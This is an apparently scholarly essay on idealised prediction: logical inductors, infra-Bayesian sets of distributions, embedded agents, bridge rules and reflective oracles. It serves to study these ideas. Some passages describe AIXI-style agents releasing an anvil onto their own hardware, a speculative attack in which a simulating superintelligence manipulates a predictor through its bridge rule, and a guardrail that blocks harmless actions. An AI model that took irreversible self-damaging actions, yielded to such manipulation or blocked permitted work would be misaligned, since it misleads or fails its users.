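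A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above, so it can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5 before that, and it gains 50 cents on every later purchase.

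A trader can also profit from statements that are never settled. Suppose neither of two statements is provable, but the deductive process proves that at least one of them is true. A trader who bought ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents spent $5, and the shares are now worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion. The criterion is weaker than a requirement to avoid every Dutch book, because it covers only strategies that an efficient program can carry out. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process and give an algorithm for constructing one.

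### How the algorithm sets prices

The traders' orders depend on today's prices, but the algorithm has to choose prices that leave those orders unprofitable. This would be impossible for some traders. For example, the statement "this statement's price today is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents and false at 50 cents or more. A trader that buys below 50 cents and switches abruptly to selling at 50 cents would therefore make money at every price.

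Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require strategies to be continuous, which means a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in the order. If a trader with a continuous strategy buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between.

The first component of the algorithm, the *market maker*, finds prices for a single trader. It uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, without going above $1 or below $0. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. For example, a trader whose order, in shares, is 0.8 minus the price in dollars buys 0.3 shares at 50 cents and none at 80 cents, so 80 cents is the fixed point. At a fixed point, the trader can only buy shares for $1 or sell them for nothing, which can't make a profit in any world.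 The algorithm searches for a close enough approximation that the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, so its gains over all days total less than $1.

A second component, the *budgeter*, scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a fixed budget in any plausible world. The *trading firm* then combines all polynomial-time traders into one. It includes a copy of trader k for every whole-dollar budget b, weighted by 2^−(k+b), and trader k starts trading on day k. These weights keep the firm from ever losing more than $2.

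If any trader could make unlimited gains at limited risk, the firm's total gains would also be unlimited, because they include a weighted share of that trader's gains. But the market maker sets each day's prices to keep the firm's total gains below $1, so no trader exploits the market.

### Patterns that run ahead of proof

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the properties of logical inductors by describing, for each property, a trader that would exploit any market without it.

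*Convergence* is the simplest case. If a statement's price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share low and sell it high. So every price must converge. The limiting prices satisfy the rules of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable statement. For a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price approached 0, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 on an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world.

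Convergence by itself is easy, since a program could assign every statement probability zero until a proof appeared. *Provability induction* is a more impressive result. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of provable statements, the logical inductor's probability for the nth statement on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are.

For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows, and no general proof covers all inputs. For each n, the statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write but may be very slow to verify by running the program. After enough cases, a logical inductor gives each new statement a high probability by day n, perhaps millions of years before the run would finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's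 unproved formulas after verifying many of them. The inductor also learns that exactly one of the three outputs must occur, so the probabilities it gives them add up to nearly 1 even when it can't predict which one is right.

Other sequences mix true and false statements with no pattern the traders can detect. If the same fraction p of statements is true in the long run whichever available method the traders use to select them, the prices approach p. The price of "this digit is a 7" therefore approaches 10% for increasingly remote digits of pi, assuming the digits are hard to predict. The same theorem would justify the 70% guess about theory A if no efficient trader could distinguish the outputs of A's computation from tosses of a coin with a 70% chance of a 1.

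The *calibration* guarantee is that, among statements priced near 80%, the fraction that are true approaches 80% if it converges. It may not converge, because true statements can come in clusters. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a remote digit of pi determines whether a block's statements are all true or all false. The right price for each statement is 50%, yet after a block of a million true statements, about 90% or more of the statements priced at 50% will have been true. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. The guarantee is stronger if the inductor learns whether earlier statements were true before pricing the next one.

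### Prices for statements about prices

A logical inductor also learns to give accurate probabilities for statements about its own prices. Over time, its current price for a statement approaches its expectation of that statement's future price, so it can't keep expecting its prices to rise.

A logical inductor still works on statements that contradict their own prices. For the sequence "the price of this statement on day n is below 80 cents", the prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on. Replacing 80 cents with 50 gives nearly the previous section's question of whether a predictor's next number will be below 1/2, and the inductor's probability approaches 1/2.

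The 50-cent sequence is also a form of Putnam's construction, since each statement is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 1/2. A program that ran the inductor's algorithm could predict every answer, and the inductor would lose about one bit per statement relative to that program. This doesn't violate the criterion, because such a program is too slow to be one of the traders. Logical inductors can fail to learn computable patterns, but only those that no efficient trader can exploit.

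The framework also covers ordinary observations. Garrabrant and colleagues note that some of the statements could describe the pixels of a webcam image, so one inductor could learn about both logic and the physical world. In the limit, the inductor's probability for any string of observed bits is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture assigns to that string. A predictor that uses the inductor on any particular day has only an approximation of these limiting probabilities.

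### No promise for a particular day

The criterion doesn't restrict the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days, so we could set every price to zero for the first billion days. The theorems about "the nth statement on day n" hold only after some unknown number of days.

No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could take any statement and any level below 100%, and return a deadline after which the statement's price would stay above that level if the statement were provable. We could then decide whether a statement was provable by searching for a proof while checking its price after the deadlines for 99%, 99.9% and so on. If the statement were provable, we would eventually find a proof. If it were not, its limiting price would be below 100%, so we would eventually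 see the price below one of those levels after its deadline. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can supply the deadlines.

The specific algorithm does have a finite bound, but it is far too weak to be useful. The firm gains less than $1 in total, and its other traders can lose at most $2 between them, so trader number k with budget b can gain at most

3 × 2^(k+b) dollars

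For trader number 100 with a $1 budget, the bound is about 8 × 10^30 dollars. If a pricing error earned that trader a dollar a day, the bound would allow the error to last for about 8 × 10^30 days. Like the harm bounds for the cautious guardrail, this bound grows with 1/weight rather than log(1/weight).

The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. To set one day's prices, it tries possible price lists one after another, checking each against every combination of truth values for the statements being traded. With 100 statements, each list has to be checked against about 10^30 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the method as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and compare it with Solomonoff's predictor rather than with practical statistical methods. They suggest that a version with much simpler traders in a limited domain might work, but did not test one.

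Users also can't direct the algorithm at a particular question. Someone who needs to know whether a reactor simulation ends in a meltdown could put that question into a sequence of similar ones about other reactors, and the theorems would then apply to the sequence. But the answer for their reactor might come from the early period, when prices can be arbitrarily bad.

Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner's confidence in a universal statement should approach certainty as it sees all the statement's instances. No computable method can satisfy this and also become fully consistent in the limit. A logical inductor approaches certainty that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than any given computable length, but its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below 1.

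### Later work on the framework

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) gives a different account of fair bets on unproved statements, and also considers traders with limited computation. MacFie connects this account to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs, which would establish a statement with high probability when a full proof would require too many resources. On MacFie's account, these probabilities would be partly subjective. Similarly, two logical inductors can give very different prices for the same statement for a long time.

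In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related theory in which an agent has to test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that yield the rewards they predict. A system that only predicts doesn't need these tests, because the deductive process settles bets without requiring any action.

Work from 2026 still treats logical uncertainty as an open area. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to a problem about programs that can read each other's code. FairBot, for example, cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. When its search for proofs is limited, it either finds one or doesn't, and a probability would let it use weaker evidence. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* suggests assigning probabilities to "impossible worlds",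 sets of statements that needn't be consistent. Logical induction's plausible worlds are similar, except that they must agree with what the deductive process has proved so far.

### What faster theorem-proving changes

Garrabrant and colleagues opened their 2016 paper with two examples of mathematical uncertainty, the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis no longer serves as an example. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and two organisations that support Lean endorsed it the next day. In the framework's terms, AI has made the deductive process much faster, and a predictor can now look up the answers to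 some famous questions instead of estimating them.

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million, and Garrabrant and colleagues asked how much that should raise our confidence in the conjecture. Other mathematicians soon lowered the bound to 246, where it stayed for about twelve years. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026) that the bound then fell to 240, 212 and 186 within a few days, the last two steps with AI. The conjecture was still open at that point, in early September 2026. Logical induction gives no practical way to calculate how much each new bound should raise our confidence.

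Many ordinary computations also remain infeasible even with faster proofs. Known methods for finding the digit of pi in position 10^100 need at least about 10^100 steps, so 10% remains the sensible probability that it is a 7. A predictor's theories raise many questions of this type, about what a long simulation outputs for a particular input. Some will have a short proof that avoids running the simulation, but we have no reason to expect one for most of them. The theorem about uncomputable deadlines also holds regardless of the prover's speed.

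More proofs could still help with the remaining questions. The stronger calibration theorem requires feedback on earlier statements, and a fast prover supplies more of it. People could also use newly settled statements to check a practical predictor's earlier probabilities, provided the predictor didn't already have the answers.

A proof also settles only the statement as written. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions and assumptions, but experts still have to examine what the formal theorem means. For a predictor, the gap between a formal statement and the intended question can be much wider. A proof that a simulated pressure tank withstands 15 bar removes all logical uncertainty about that claim, but the real tank may have a flaw that the simulation leaves out.

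## Theories that describe only part of the world

Better handling of logical uncertainty doesn't help if every theory leaves out the flaw in the tank. In a Bayesian mixture, each theory must assign a probability to everything in the data, so in a world much larger than the predictor, each theory will be wrong about something. *Infra-Bayesianism* allows a theory to describe one part of the data and leave the rest open. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the framework in 2020 for agents that learn by acting. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which they wrote as Diffractor and Vanessa, presents it as a way to solve the problem of non-realizability.

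### How Bayes' rule can discard a true regularity

Suppose the data are a string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and every odd-numbered bit is a fair coin toss. The predictor has two theories with equal priors. Theory A correctly predicts that every even bit is 0, but it gives each odd bit a 95% chance of being 1. Theory B treats every bit as a fair coin toss.

Theory A has no loss on the even bits. On an odd bit its average loss is −½ ln 0.95 − ½ ln 0.05, or about 1.524 nats. Theory B loses ln 2 on each bit, which adds up to about 1.386 nats per pair, so A loses about 0.137 nats more per pair than B. After 1,000 pairs with equally many 0s and 1s in the odd positions, the odds favour B by about 10^60 to 1. The predictor then gives the next even bit a 50% chance of being 1, although the last 1,000 even bits were all 0.

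If A had given the odd bits a 93% chance of being 1, it would have beaten B, and the predictor would have learned the pattern in the even bits. So whether the predictor learns that pattern depends on the size of an unrelated error. Kosoy describes this kind of failure in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

We could fix the example by adding the correct full theory, in which even bits are 0 and odd bits are fair, and it would beat B by 0.69 nats per pair. But this is harder to do in a larger world. Suppose each even bit comes with ten other bits instead of one, and a third theory predicts those ten with 80% accuracy but treats the even bit as a coin toss. This theory gains about 1.9 nats per round on the ten bits and loses only 0.69 on the even bit, compared with a theory that is right about the even bit and treats the other ten as coin tosses, so Bayes'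 rule again discards the regularity in the even bits.

A theory that combines the two would do better than either, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If a world has 20 separate parts, with ten candidate theories for each, there are 200 partial theories and 10^20 complete ones. If one part is too complicated for any of its ten candidates, all 10^20 complete theories are wrong. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, because they can only work with theories of limited complexity.

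### Sets of distributions

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Hypothesis E, for example, contains every distribution under which the even bits are certain to be 0. The odd bits can be fair, biased or uncomputable. E is true if the real process is in the set. Every hypothesis has to be closed and *convex*, which means that any average of two of its members is also a member.

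Averaging all of E into a single distribution would defeat the purpose, because that distribution would make definite forecasts about the odd bits and could be wrong about them, as A was.

The idea of using sets comes from *imprecise probability*, an older theory that Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and others developed. They call such a set a *credal set*. A credal set gives each statement a lower and an upper probability, which are the lowest and highest probabilities that its members assign. Under E, the probability that an even bit is 1 is 0, and the probability that an odd bit is 1 can be anything from 0 to 1.

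Logical induction treats a probability as a single price. Imprecise probability uses two, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes as the highest acceptable buying price and the lowest acceptable selling price. Somebody who knows only E would pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if the next odd bit is 1, and would sell one for no less than $1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a reason to want this extra freedom. Heads in about half of 100 tosses is evidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A Bayesian may assign the same 50% to an untossed coin of unknown bias. A credal set can distinguish the two by giving the untossed coin an interval from 0 to 1.

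### Choosing and updating with the worst case in mind

An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the action with the best worst case, meaning the highest expected reward under the distribution in the set that is least favourable to that action. Suppose it knows only E and can have one of two tickets. One pays 40 cents if the next even bit is 0, and the other pays $1 if the next odd bit is 1. In the worst case, the first ticket is worth 40 cents and the second is worth nothing, so the agent takes the first. A Bayesian who thinks each odd bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 values the second ticket at 50 cents and takes that. If an infra-Bayesian agent has several hypotheses, it works out the worst case within each and averages the results using its prior.

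The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. Combined with worst-case choice, this can make an agent abandon its own plan. For example, suppose someone draws a marble from Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. If the marble is yellow, the agent wins $1. Otherwise, the agent learns only that it isn't yellow, guesses red or blue, and wins $1 if the guess is correct.

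Before the draw, the plan to guess blue pays off if the marble is blue or yellow. Exactly 60 of the 90 marbles are, so the plan is worth 2/3 of a dollar. The plan to guess red pays off if the marble is red or yellow. As few as 30 marbles could be, so its worst-case value is 1/3 of a dollar. The agent therefore plans to guess blue. If it then learns that the marble isn't yellow and updates each distribution separately, the probability of blue is between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches to red.

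Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents the switch by keeping track of what the agent would have won in the cases that the observation ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the procedure. For each distribution, the agent keeps the original probabilities of the remaining outcomes and adds a constant, the expected reward from the excluded ones. If the urn has b blue marbles, the constant is (60 − b)/90 dollars, and the two guesses are worth

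blue: b/90 + (60 − b)/90 = 2/3

red: 30/90 + (60 − b)/90, which falls to 1/3 when b = 60

The agent therefore still guesses blue, and a final rescaling doesn't change the comparison. If every hypothesis contains just one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form.

### Guarantees for agents

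For an agent of this kind, regret over T rounds is T × V minus its expected total reward, where V is the highest average reward per round that an agent that knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. Nature may choose a different distribution from the true set in every round, and its choice may depend on the agent's past actions.

The first bounds were for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among levers. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved that, for a large class of these problems, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to a constant times √T. Over a million rounds, the average shortfall per round is then around a constant times one thousandth. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, improved the constant and proved a √T bound for agents that move between a finite number of states, where the best earlier bound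 grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithms aren't computationally efficient.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case, where actions are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. Kosoy and Pathak had a T^(2/3) bound, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T. The paper also proves that several small generalisations are *NP-hard*, meaning that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for them and most researchers doubt that one exists. One of these generalisations replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list.

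There is little experimental evidence so far. Aryal and colleagues built a proof-of-concept agent for problems with a few outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents in an environment designed to have this kind of uncertainty.

These theorems still assume that the class contains a true hypothesis. This assumption is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability because the hypothesis doesn't have to be complete. The set of all distributions satisfies it trivially, but the reward an agent can guarantee under that hypothesis is usually too low for the bound to be useful. The agent does about as well as the most useful true hypothesis in its class allows.

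### Learning without rewards

A system that only predicts has no rewards, so it can't calculate the constant in the update rule. The constant matters because if a yellow marble had earned no reward, the best plan would have been to guess red. The same observation therefore requires different updates for different rewards.

A predictor has no plan to abandon, so it might seem safe for it to update each distribution separately. But then it may never learn. Suppose it starts with hypotheses E and B, each with prior 1/2. Its combined set contains the average of B with each member of E. Some members of E gave zero probability to the odd bits that actually came up. In their averages, Bayes' rule moves all the weight to B. However many zeros appear in the even positions, the upper probability that the next even bit is 1 therefore stays at 50%. (Philosophers discuss a similar problem as *belief inertia*.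 Someone who starts with the whole interval from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis still has the whole interval after any ordinary evidence.)

Appel and Kosoy's forecasting algorithm, the Robust Universal Estimator, avoids this with a betting market, an idea they take partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. If we treat each pair of bits as one observation, E's bettor wins when a forecast gives the even bit some chance of being 1 and that bit is 0, and it neither wins nor loses on the odd bit.

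With the three hypotheses A, B and E, E's bettor starts with about a sixth of the wealth. Each forecast of 50% for an even bit multiplies the bettor's wealth by about 1.71. This can happen at most three times, because a fourth would give the bettor more money than the market contains. The predictor therefore learns the regularity quickly, and the odd bits don't undo this learning.

For a finite class H, the general theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

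total squared distance from the forecasts to the true set ≤ ln(2|H|/δ)

The *Hellinger distance* used here is 0 if the forecast belongs to the set and never exceeds 1. For a million hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 17.5, regardless of the number of observations. This limit is close to the one Bayes' rule guarantees when one complete theory is true, and it applies to each true partial hypothesis in the class.

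The algorithm returns a single ordinary distribution, so a predictor can use partial hypotheses without reporting intervals. But the forecast for the odd bits has no guarantee, since any forecast for them is compatible with E. A user who sees 0% for the even bit and 50% for the odd one can't tell whether the 50% reflects evidence or ignorance.

### Reporting an interval

The predictor could show the difference by reporting 0 for the even bit and an interval from 0 to 1 for the odd one. The upper end of an interval matters most when the question is about harm, as it does for a guardrail that uses the most alarming plausible theory, while the lower end matters for a claim that something is safe.

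Intervals are harder to score than single probabilities, because the interval from 0 to 1 is never wrong. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a version of this problem in which the learner predicts a set of possible outcomes, without probabilities. One example is a car whose motion depends on physics, which can be learned, and on its driver, whose choices are left open. A prediction is *overconfident* if the actual outcome isn't in the predicted set, and *underconfident* if the set includes something that the true hypothesis rules out. Observations can reveal that a prediction was overconfident, but they can't directly reveal that it was underconfident, because that would require knowing the true hypothesis.

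Theories that describe only part of the world are slower to learn. Suppose there are 1,000 lamps, one of which is on whenever anyone looks at it, while the others may be on or off. There are 1,000 hypotheses about which lamp it is. If each hypothesis always predicted a single definite outcome, a good learner would make at most nine mistakes. Here, even the best learner can make 999, because seeing a lamp off eliminates only one hypothesis. Kosoy proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds is either bounded by a constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. The proof assumes that the class contains the true set-valued hypothesis.

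Intervals can also become too wide to be useful. Suppose each component of a reactor works with probability 99%, but the predictor has no information about how the failures are related. The probability that ten components all work is between 90% and 99%. For 100 components, it is between 0% and 99%. Assuming that failures are independent would give about 37%, but the evidence may not support that assumption.

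An interval can even widen when the predictor learns something, an effect philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose the probability of a statement X could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone writes X on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, then paints over the heads and tails marks. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. If the coin lands with X facing up, it has landed heads if and only if X is true, so the probability of heads is now anywhere from 0 to 1. The same happens if the negation faces up.

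The predictor also has to keep the set itself, because intervals for separate statements lose information. In Ellsberg's urn, blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3. The probability of "blue or yellow" is exactly 2/3, but this can't be derived from those two intervals.

To answer a question, the predictor therefore has to search the set for the lowest and highest probabilities. This search can be very hard, though Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results don't establish how hard, because they are about agents that choose actions. Suppose a hypothesis requires only that some complicated logical formula is true. The upper probability of another statement is then 1 if it is consistent with the formula and 0 if it isn't, and nobody knows an efficient way to check consistency for every formula. The predictor can therefore be logically uncertain about the ends of the interval too.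 If it stops the search early, it may miss the distribution with the highest probability of harm and report an interval that is too narrow.

In the pressure tank example, a partial hypothesis might predict that fills up to 10 bar almost never burst the tank and make no prediction about higher pressures. For a fill to 15 bar, it allows any burst probability from 0 to 1, which is better than the one in a million that the predictor gave earlier. But the hypothesis that fills at *any* pressure almost never burst the tank fits the record equally well. If the two have equal weights, averaging their worst cases gives a burst probability of up to about 50%, and a guardrail would block the fill. It could block harmless new actions for the same reason, so partial hypotheses don't prevent the overcaution that very large classes of complete theories cause.

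## How a predictor can locate itself in the world it models

A partial theory, like a complete one, describes only the data, though it need not predict all of it. A theory of the rain gauge's readings may simulate the whole atmosphere, but it need not represent the predictor's own computer in the basement, whose memory chip can overheat. If a technician swaps the gauge for one that reads in inches, the theories represent the swap only as a sudden change in the numbers.

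In the classical picture of a learning agent, Kosoy told AXRP, the agent is just an input channel and an output channel, and there is no physical world. Researchers call the wall around such an agent a *Cartesian boundary*, after Descartes' separation of mind from body. Solomonoff's predictor has only the input channel, which Soares (2015) compares to a small slit in the wall in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*.

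Soares asks how to restate Solomonoff's prediction problem for a predictor built from parts of its world. The set of possible worlds should then include only those that run the predictor's program, but Soares knows of no satisfactory definition of a world running a program. It is also unclear whether a predictor should get credit for making its surroundings easier to predict.

A predictor can also be too large for any of its own theories to simulate. Suppose it considers 1,000 theories and runs each for up to a million steps per observation. Running them all takes up to a billion steps, so a world that contains this predictor performs more steps per observation than any one theory can. Soares concludes that such a predictor gives zero probability to its own existence. This may be harmless for predicting rain, because a fast program can give the right probabilities for the gauge without simulating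 the basement, but it matters if the readings depend on what the predictor computes.

### The anvil problem

*Naturalized Induction*, an Alignment Forum page, lists the "anvil problem" among the limits of systems that approximate AIXI. In this problem, such an agent runs on a computer with an anvil hanging above it, and one of the agent's actions releases the anvil. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as assuming that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The agent can foresee that its camera will go dark, but it plans as if it will keep choosing good actions afterwards, so it might drop the anvil for a small reward.

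A system that only predicts can't release the anvil and has no plans that require its own survival, but its beliefs matter if someone else releases the anvil. Solomonoff's class includes theories in which the data stop when the anvil lands. But a working predictor has never recorded the end of its own data, so those theories fit the record no better than theories in which the data continue. The odds between them still come from the prior, as they did for the pressure tank's first fill to 15 bar.

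Log loss doesn't penalise a mistake here, because nobody scores a computer's forecasts after it has been crushed. But people may still need the answer. If the same computer runs a flood alarm, its operators will want to know whether tonight's maintenance could disable it.

Soares's Heating Up game also combines a choice problem with a belief problem. A box holds ten prizes, and an agent can take one of them or try to crack the box open and take them all. Cracking it requires a very long computation, and the box destroys the prizes if a thermometer shows that the agent is too hot. The agent has to know how much heat its own thinking will produce, but a model with only input and output channels cannot represent that heat.

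A predictor can have the same problem without choosing between prizes. Suppose someone asks it whether the server room will pass 40°C in the next hour. A quick calculation would leave the room at 35°C, and a thorough one would heat it to 41°C. If the predictor's theories omit its own computer, it may calculate thoroughly, answer "no", and be wrong because the calculation heated the room. Forecasts of the electricity bill, or of how fast other programs on the same machine will run, can go wrong in the same way.

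### Learning about the hardware from data

A predictor needs a way to connect a physical theory to its data, such as the bridging hypothesis that Demski and Garrabrant mention. Kosoy and Appel call such connections *bridge rules* in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An agent's bridge rules translate physical states into observations and chosen actions into physical events. A predictor needs only the first translation, but Kosoy and Appel expect bridge rules to take more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

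Kosoy and Appel raise against their own argument the objection that a predictor can learn its bridge rule, and everything else about its hardware, from data. If the rule takes 10,000 bits, Solomonoff's regret bound rises by 10,000 bits over the predictor's whole life, and a single camera image contains far more data than that. In a comment on *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), the LessWrong post that announced Soares's report, benjyhirsch suggests giving the computer in the Heating Up game sensors for its own heat. The computer's observations would then include facts about its place in the world.

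Kosoy and Appel reply that complexity can hurt practical learners much more than Solomonoff's bound suggests. An agent that has to guess an n-digit password, and learns only whether each guess was right, may need 10^n attempts. But this example depends on the agent having to act. A predictor that sees the password typed in loses about 3.3 bits per digit and then knows it. For a learner that only predicts, the main remaining problem with a long bridge rule is the computing time needed to find it among many alternatives.

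Their example of a towel thrown over the camera is harder to answer. "All pixels are black" is a short description of the data, so a theory can include, in few extra bits, an exception under which everything changes after the camera goes dark. The exception is physically absurd, because a camera is a complicated object with no special role in the laws of nature. But if it takes only 30 bits, the theory keeps about a billionth of the plain theory's weight until somebody covers the camera. A weight that small hardly changes a forecast, but it could matter to the cautious guardrail discussed earlier, which has to consider every sufficiently plausible theory that predicts harm.

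A predictor behind a Cartesian boundary also assumes its own existence, so it can't use that existence as evidence. Kosoy and Appel point out that we accept the theory of evolution partly because it explains why we exist, and then use it to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics.

Kosoy and Appel also describe an attack through the bridge rule. A superintelligence in some hypothetical universe could simulate a predictor's surroundings and make the simulated data very easy to locate. If this shortened the bridge rule by 500 bits, a simplicity prior would favour the simulation by a factor of 2^500. The attacker could then make the simulated data differ from the real data at a moment of its choosing. They imagine an agent tricked into an irreversible action. A pure predictor would only give a false forecast, though that could still mislead its users. The attack is speculative,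 and it requires the victim to work out the attacker's motives in some detail.

Learning from data should work well for faults that recur and leave a trace, such as a chip that corrupts the record whenever it overheats. For a fault that would destroy its computer, the predictor can learn from what happened to other computers, provided it has a theory in which its own computer is of the same kind. The reply fails if no theory in the class describes a world that contains the predictor and responds to its output.

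### Reflective oracles

Game theorists call the problem of finding such a class the *grain-of-truth problem*. Suppose predictors A and B each publish forecasts, and each reads the other's. A's class needs a theory of B, but adding one changes A's forecasts, which makes B's theory of A out of date. Correcting B's theory changes B's forecasts, and then A's theory of B is out of date too. Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop for agents that choose their best response to each other. The solution has to be a class that already contains the predictors defined over it.

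Wyeth and Hutter apply Solomonoff's mixture to a sequence that alternates between an agent's actions and its observations. Because the agent plans, it is harder to compute than any theory in the mixture, so the mixture doesn't include the process that generates its actions. Even if every observation repeats the action before it, there are action sequences for which the mixture's probability of the repeat does not converge to 1. These sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would produce one. The underlying theorem is only about prediction, so an uncomputable sequence from any other source could have the same effect. Rescaling the mixture's forecasts to add up to 1 removes the problem for deterministic environments.

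In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) supplied the tool for a more general solution. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the oracle can answer consistently for all programs at once if it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, the threshold in the question. For example, suppose M asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always says yes, M always outputs 0, and if it always says no, M always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle flips a fair coin, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where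 random answers are allowed.

A predictor can use the oracle to find any program's probabilities by repeated halving. It checks whether a probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. It can then average over every program that has access to the oracle. With small technical adjustments, this mixture is also a program with access to the oracle, so the class it averages over includes worlds that contain predictors like itself.

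Most of this literature is about players in games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs strategies that approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, even if the players don't know the game. Those results don't apply to a predictor that takes no actions, but Meulemans and colleagues show that the usual regret bound still holds for it, now for a class that includes its own world.

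The main drawback of reflective oracles is the computation they require. Some are limit-computable, like Solomonoff's forecasts. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but call its unlimited use of computation a serious limitation. The approach therefore doesn't remove Soares's difficulty for a predictor with a fixed time limit. The oracle also has to assign probabilities to programs that run forever without producing an output, and it can divide the missing probability arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1.

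### Predicting one's own outputs

Meulemans and colleagues study agents whose theories describe a whole *universe*, including the agent itself. These agents update on their own actions as well as their observations, so an agent can treat its own behaviour as evidence about the rest of the world.

Meulemans and colleagues use the example of a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice expects the copy to cooperate if it does, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium for such agents and prove that their idealised agents approach one of these equilibria. The equilibrium is subjective, meaning that each agent acts well according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong about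 actions that nobody takes.

Their convergence theorem for predictions still requires the class to contain the actual universe, but it holds for any policy the agent follows, good or bad. A printed forecast is formally an action, so a pure predictor is the special case of an agent that prints forecasts by a fixed rule and doesn't plan ahead.

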